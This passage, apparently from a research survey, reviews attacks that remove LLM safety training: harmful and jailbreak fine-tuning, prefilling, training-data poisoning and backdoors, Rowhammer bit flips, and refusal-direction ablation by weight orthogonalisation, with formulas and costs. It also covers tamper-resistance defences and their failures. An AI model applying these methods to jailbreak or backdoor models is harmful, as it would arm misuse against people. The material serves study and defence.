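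The Alpaca and Dolly results are the hardest for developers to deal with, because a customer with no bad intentions could produce them by accident. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Developers cannot filter out data just because it is useful, and Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might look for the harmless examples that weaken refusals the most. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* later applied that idea in an attack on OpenAI models.

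A company that runs the training can add refusals to the customer's data. Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, even 1,000 refusals reduced it only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) combined fine-tuning with prompts and tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacker adds a jailbreak to the training examples so that the model learns to comply with it, then uses the same jailbreak to prompt the fine-tuned model. Some versions use the competing objectives and mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues had described for prompts. At the time of the tests, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened fine-tuning data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

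### Safety training that changes only the first tokens

Five gradient steps are very few compared with the work that goes into safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely as it was.

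Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of such an opening by itself, Qi and colleagues tested the version of Llama 2 without safety training. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore do well on tests by teaching a model little more than to open its replies with a refusal.

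Qi and colleagues then measured where in a reply the training had made a difference. They took a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, and at each position *k* compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of the untrained one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the model without safety training did.

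Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer is now 500 times less likely, but someone who supplies that token will get the rest as easily as before.

Training rarely targets what a model does after the opening of its reply. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it has written itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for one.

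An attacker who runs the model can write the opening of its reply, a technique known as prefilling. Anthropic also offered prefilling to Claude customers at the time, to give them more control over replies. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 2 7B Chat was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Prefix injection and GCG use the prompt to obtain a similar opening, and repeated sampling at a high temperature sometimes produces one by chance.

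Fine-tuning fits the same account. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, so training changed the model's predictions for those tokens most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The opening does not fully determine the rest of the reply, though. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave the newer Llama 3.1 8B a generic agreeable opening, which raised its ASR only from 13% to 20% on the BeaverTails test set. Qi and colleagues had used the beginnings of actual harmful answers, which give the model more to continue, so the two results do not establish whether newer safety training goes deeper. A model may also represent harm internally that its words do not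 reflect. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. The activations at those markers clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer.

### Two remedies for shallow training

If the trouble is that models never practise stopping, developers can make them practise. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to produce the refusal after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer:

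$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep giving its old answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. With α = 0.2, the results were:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
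|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a standard comparison of answers to ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance to prefilling improved the most, as expected, since the training examples closely resemble that attack. GCG remained fairly effective. The retrained model was also still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although in several cases the ASR was lower than against the original model.

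Against fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues proposed holding the first few tokens close to the original model. Their method multiplies the gradient at each token by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a token more probable than the original did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. For example, suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.02, so learning there has almost stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value used after the fifth token, it is still 0.89.

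After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this method, Llama 2 had an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after normal fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models still learned useful tasks, though Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after normal fine-tuning. Only a company that runs the training can impose this method, because anyone with the weights can use normal fine-tuning instead.

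*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced safety training examples in stages to deepen the training. A measure of how strongly training suppressed harmful replies at token positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The models also resisted prefilling better.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Fine-tuning can also add an exception to a model's refusals while leaving them otherwise in place. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker can use any phrase as the trigger, unlike the universal triggers of 2019, which exploited associations that models had already learned.

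In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 plain harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that ended in a three-word trigger, paired with harmful answers. The model then gave replies with the worst harmfulness rating to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger, so a safety test without the trigger would have shown little wrong.

An attacker who cannot run the training may still manage to slip text into the training data, an attack known as poisoning. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would require an unrealistic number of poisoned documents.

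Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish.

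The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but was not reliable at any size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor.

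Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. Many backdoors that are more dangerous show up only after further training. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model, switch from English to German. They did this by resuming its training from a halfway point, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

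They tested harmful requests by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse such requests unless a trigger followed. On Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results do not show that 250 web pages can jailbreak a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and earlier studies disagree about this. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that attackers were already limited more by getting text into a training set than by how many documents they needed. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could make that page longer.

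### Direct edits and bit flips

An attacker who has the weights can plant a behaviour by calculation, without training on examples of it. Suppose that a trigger produces the vector *k* at the input to one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, and that the attacker wants the output to be *v*. The edit

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

gives $W'k = v$ exactly and leaves the output unchanged for any input at right angles to *k*. Other inputs usually overlap with *k* a little, so the edit can have side effects, and the attacker has to find a *v* that leads to the wanted text. A related edit removes the direction associated with refusal from the weights.

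Bit-flip attacks alter weights stored in a computer's memory. *BitHydra* (2025) describes the usual method, Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attacker needs to run code on the machine that hosts the model but does not need physical access to it. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping just the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

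*PrisonBreak* (2024) reports jailbreaking models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights by flipping at most 25 bits. The researchers used full harmful replies from uncensored models as targets, because when they aimed only for an agreeable opening, as GCG does, the altered models repeated "Sure" or agreed and immediately refused. They also chose the bits that did the least damage to normal output. *TFL* (2026) allows up to 50 flips and, in its main result, confines them to the last layer, which produces the token scores. BitHydra instead aims to make the model more expensive to run.

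These attacks are harder than the small numbers make them sound. The attacker has to work out in advance which bits to change, and those bits have to sit in memory cells that Rowhammer can flip. *TFL* reports about 5.5 million flippable bits in its test machine's memory. Large models usually run on graphics processors, where, according to *PrisonBreak*, studies have found several orders of magnitude fewer flips than on ordinary processors.

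### Can open weights resist tampering?

A company can protect its fine-tuning service by screening uploads and constraining training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Several defences try to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack. At each step, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current weights θ and measures how harmful the resulting model is. The loss is

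$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}\big(f_{\mathrm{attack}(\theta)}\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal. The developer then adjusts the original weights to lower this loss, while a further term preserves ordinary abilities.

Another defence, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones, a small attack step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\, g_b^\top g_h$. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The ordinary loss then rises with each attack step, so the model should get worse at everything else as it gets better at harmful answers.

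Such defences have seldom held up when other researchers tested them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review which found that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defence in independent tests resisted several hundred. One reason is that an attacker can try many training settings and a paper may report only a few. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran nine tampering methods on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each pair. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%.

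Every model failed against at least one method, scoring above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Without the limit on lost ability, some results would have been misleading. For example, Qwen3 8B became very compliant under one attack, but its test accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers may have been of little use.

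Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's test accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves and tuned two of them. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, one of the tuned defences, Booster, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, both tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82.

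Kuo and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. TAR and SEAM guard against training but leave the harmful knowledge in the weights, so they removed the refusal direction instead. On BeaverTails, this raised the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Those figures count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version, chosen using separate requests, the ASR was 58% with SEAM but only 6% with TAR, so the evidence against SEAM is much stronger. Kuo and colleagues also proposed including this edit in the defence's training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

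A more durable approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored harmless ones. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

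O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the relevant passage. The tests used multiple-choice and completion questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they measured what the models knew and not whether the models would refuse. Filtering offers little protection against requests that need no specialist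 knowledge, such as one for an insulting limerick. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the public biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make.

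## 2023 to 2026: finding and removing the refusal direction

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can remove its refusals without knowing how the model produces them. In 2023 researchers began looking for refusal in models' activations, using methods they had developed to study concepts such as honesty. By mid-2024 they could prevent most refusals in many open-weight models by removing a single direction from each model's residual stream.

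### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of up to several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers think models instead represent concepts as directions, so that a concept is present to the extent that the activation points in its direction. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found directions for concepts including truth, humour, sentiment and language.

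Researchers usually find a direction by contrasting two sets of inputs. To find one for rudeness, a researcher could record a model's activations on a hundred requests for rude limericks and a hundred for polite ones, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector may reflect an accidental difference between the two sets, and the model may not use it. To test whether it affects behaviour, the researcher adds it to the activations while the model writes something else, such as a letter to a landlord, and checks whether the letter turns rude.

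*Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to two papers from 2023. Turner and colleagues proposed controlling a model by changing its activations as it runs, which researchers now call activation steering. Zou, who also led the work on GCG, worked with different colleagues to develop representation engineering, which covers both reading concepts from activations and using them for control. Early attempts to steer refusal had mixed results. According to Arditi and colleagues, one team found a vector that changed how often a model chose to refuse in multiple-choice questions but had little effect on longer replies.

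Li and colleagues had more success in a paper first posted in January 2024. They wrote 90 pairs of requests that differed by as little as one word, such as how to "poison" or "pamper" a dog, and kept the pairs where the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. At each layer, they subtracted the harmless request's activation at the last token from the harmful request's. Some of the numbers in these differences varied a lot from pair to pair, probably because they depended on the subject of the request. Li and colleagues set those numbers to zero and averaged the rest to get a "safety pattern" for the layer.

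Subtracting these patterns as the model ran raised the attack success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 0.4% to 96.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 23.9% to 92.5% for Mistral 7B, judged by GPT-4 and checked by hand. The replies stayed fairly fluent, although their perplexity rose from 15.0 to 21.3 on the Llama model. Adding the patterns made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts. The method needs a different vector at every layer and a setting for how much of it to subtract.

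### Extracting one vector

In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that a single vector could do the same job at every layer. They recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the template tokens that follow the request. For each layer *l* and template position *i*, they computed the difference in means

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where μ is the average activation on harmful requests and ν the average on harmless ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such template tokens, so this gives 160 candidate vectors.

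To choose among them quickly, Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. Llama 3 tends to open its refusals with "I", for example, so the probability of "I" roughly indicates how likely it is to refuse. If *P* is the total probability of such opening tokens, the score is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They chose the vector whose removal lowered this score the most on 32 other harmful requests. It also had to make refusal the likelier response to harmless requests when they added it, and to leave the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged when they removed it.

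They ruled out vectors from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent little more than the word "I". Removing such a direction would change how the model opens its reply but might not stop it from refusing. The chosen vectors came from between a quarter and three quarters of the way through each model. When the vector was added on harmless requests, the average score was 7.7 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.1 for Llama 3 70B, barely enough to meet the condition.

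### Adding and removing the direction

Suppose each activation vector has only three numbers, and the vectors average (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is *r* = (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the refusal direction.

Activation addition makes a model more likely to refuse by adding *r* to every token's activation at the layer where the researchers found it:

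$$x' = x + r$$

If the refusal direction is (3, 4, 0), adding it to an activation of (2, 1, 3) gives (5, 5, 3). When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the refusal direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

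The product $\hat r^\top x$ measures how far *x* extends along $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *x* = (2, 1, 3), the product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from *x* leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which is at right angles to $\hat r$. The third number stays the same because the third entry of $\hat r$ is 0. Later layers could write the removed component back in, so Arditi and colleagues repeat the operation after every attention and MLP step and at every token.

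An attacker could also subtract *r* once instead of ablating it, but subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, even activations with almost no component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text less than subtraction did.

### The equivalent weight edit

Directional ablation changes activations, so the attacker has to intervene every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. Every component that adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix *W*, which turns the component's internal vector *t* into the addition *Wt*. Weight orthogonalisation replaces each of these matrices with

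$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

To see why this is equivalent, suppose that the residual stream *x* has no component along $\hat r$ when the addition arrives, so that $\hat r^\top x = 0$. Ablating the sum then gives

$$(x + Wt) - \hat r\,\hat r^\top(x + Wt) = x + (W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W)\,t = x + W't$$

The attacker also edits the embedding table, so the residual stream starts without the component and no later layer can add it. In the example, a matrix that would have added (2, 1, 3) now adds (0.8, −0.6, 3).

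The attacker can save and share the edited model, and other people can run it with ordinary software. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of the edit at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning with harmful examples is usually more work because it needs gradients and a set of harmful answers, while the weight edit needs only the requests.

### Results on 13 models

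Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with up to 72 billion weights. Some had learned to refuse by imitating example replies, and others through preference optimisation. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced harmful replies in every family, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

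They checked each reply for refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2 to check it for unsafe content, because the two measures can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb with something close to a recipe for a bath bomb. Neither reply was a refusal, and neither was harmful. In another case, an edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal and then complied.

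Arditi and colleagues compared their method with other jailbreaks on six of the models, using 159 requests from HarmBench and the benchmark's own judge. The table shows the ASR. The GCG, PAIR and no-attack runs all used each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG, a suffix for each request | PAIR | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
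| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 58.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 51.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported | 54.5% | 8.5% |

On Qwen 7B and 14B, the edit and GCG performed almost equally well, even though GCG searched separately for each request and the edit was the same for all. A universal GCG suffix, which is a fairer comparison, reached 73.3% on Qwen 7B. GCG did better than the edit on every size of Llama 2 when the system prompt was in place, but without the prompt the edit worked on most requests.

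Llama 2 still refuses some requests after the edit. The safety guidelines in its system prompt do not fully explain this, because when Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to the edited Qwen models, the attack success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B version and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B version. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, and may be able to refuse on instruction through a mechanism that the edit does not block.

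### Effects on general ability

The edited models lost an average of less than 1% on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For example, Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that models with and without refusals will answer these differently.

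Later work indicates that part of the loss came from the choice of vector. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Their method, Refusal Direction Optimization, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the direction *r*, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ablation}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{addition}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

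The first term is low when the model answers harmful requests with *r* ablated, and the second is low when it refuses harmless requests with *r* added. The third penalises any change that ablation causes in replies to harmless requests. The λs weight the terms.

Ablating directions found this way jailbroke the models about as well as ablating the difference in means, and did less damage. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8% to 47.8%, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4%. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. The difference in means therefore seems to contain something besides refusal, as expected, since it captures every average difference between two sets of requests.

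### One direction or many?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides fairly good evidence, for the models tested, that changing a single direction is enough to control refusal. The title can also be read as claiming that a model has only one representation of refusal, which the experiments do not establish. The selection procedure returns exactly one vector per model, so it could not have shown whether others would also work. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

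Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions and found whole regions of them. They searched for a set of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to one another, such that every direction in the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

controls refusal. The formula describes all the mixtures of the vectors in which none has a negative share. If $b_1$ = (1, 0, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1, 0), the cone contains the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example, and also (0.8, 0.6, 0), but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). Negative shares are not allowed because they could make one part of the mixture work against another.

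They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had a low attack success rate, especially in small models. Larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version), which may leave more room for separate directions that work.

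Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers compute new values from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found an optimised direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Two directions that can each be used to switch off refusal may therefore be two ways of interfering with the same process.

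They proposed a stricter test, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Directions λ and μ are independent if, at every layer *l* under study,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

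where $\tilde x_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when the model runs with μ ablated. In other words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other one appears. Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition to their search and looked for new directions one after another.

They found several independent directions in each model that jailbroke it far more often than random directions did, although each new one tended to work less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these together raised the attack success rate with each direction added, and ablating four or more gave a higher rate than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that refusal in that model does not depend on a single direction. It also shows why Arditi and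 colleagues could do so well with one vector, since it took four independent directions to do better.

Wollschläger and colleagues' search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, because they trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference in means. Their independence penalty also applies only to the last token of the request.

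### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests because they lack some ability or do not understand what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. The others included incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

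On Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions from different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from other requests in the same category, the similarity was about 0.96 or higher, so the differences between categories were not just sampling noise. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Some of this diversity is unsurprising, because "I have no body" and "that is illegal" have little in common except that neither answers the request.

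Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each model originally refused half of each group. At the strength they report for Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones, and none made the model more selective. Rates this high leave little room for directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which hardly affected Qwen. With it added, Qwen refused 50% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones.

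The directions did affect how the models worded their refusals. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all of its classified refusals. With the direction for incomplete questions, it called the request unclear in 76% of them, and with a general safety direction, it cited safety or ethics in all of them. The pattern was weaker on Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason given with most of the directions. These figures come from only 25 requests per direction, and a language model classified the refusals.

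Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. These small networks break an activation down into a large set of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. A small group of features was active across many categories of refusal, while a larger group, including features linked to legal disclaimers, was active in only one or a few. On this account, each direction mixes the shared features with some that are specific to its category. Adding any of these directions makes the model refuse, and the category-specific features influence the reason it gives.

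Ablation produced much larger differences between the directions. The table shows the share of originally refused harmful requests that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Best single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

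Averaging over many categories may work better because it cancels what is specific to each one. If one category gave the difference (3, 4, 2) and another (3, 4, −2), their average would be (3, 4, 0), which keeps only the shared part. Arditi and colleagues had also drawn their harmful requests from several datasets, which may have helped them find a vector that worked so generally.

These ablation results need some caution because Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% to 14.1% in the table unless the two tests differed in some important way. The judge also checked only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful. Still, the success of the mixed direction supports the claim that one well-chosen vector can suppress most refusals. The differences between categories suggest that refusal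 has more than one representation.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, cite a 2025 study finding that refusal directions transfer between languages, so the mechanism does not seem to be specific to English. In their own experiments, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of harmful requests in languages such as Spanish and German, but with more than 70% in languages with less training data, such as Swahili and Yoruba. For languages in the middle of the range, including Turkish and Hindi, a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from activations) could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model often detects the harm without activating the refusal direction strongly enough to refuse. If so, detecting harm and refusing are at least partly separate steps, and removing the refusal direction would leave much of the detection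 in place.

### Activation Surgery

An attacker may not need to know how many refusal directions there are. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of a harmful request's activations with those of a harmless "twin", worded as similarly as possible. If the original request is for a rude limerick about a landlord, the twin might ask for a kind one. The model still receives the original request, but some of its activations come from the twin, which it would have answered.

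At each layer, the method compares the two activations at the last token of the request and replaces only the numbers that differ by more than a threshold τ. If $h$ is the activation for the harmful request and $h^{\mathrm{twin}}$ the one for its twin, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = (1-m)\odot h + m\odot\big[(1-\gamma)\,h^{\mathrm{twin}} + \gamma\, h\big], \qquad m = \mathbf{1}\big(|h - h^{\mathrm{twin}}| > \tau\big)$$

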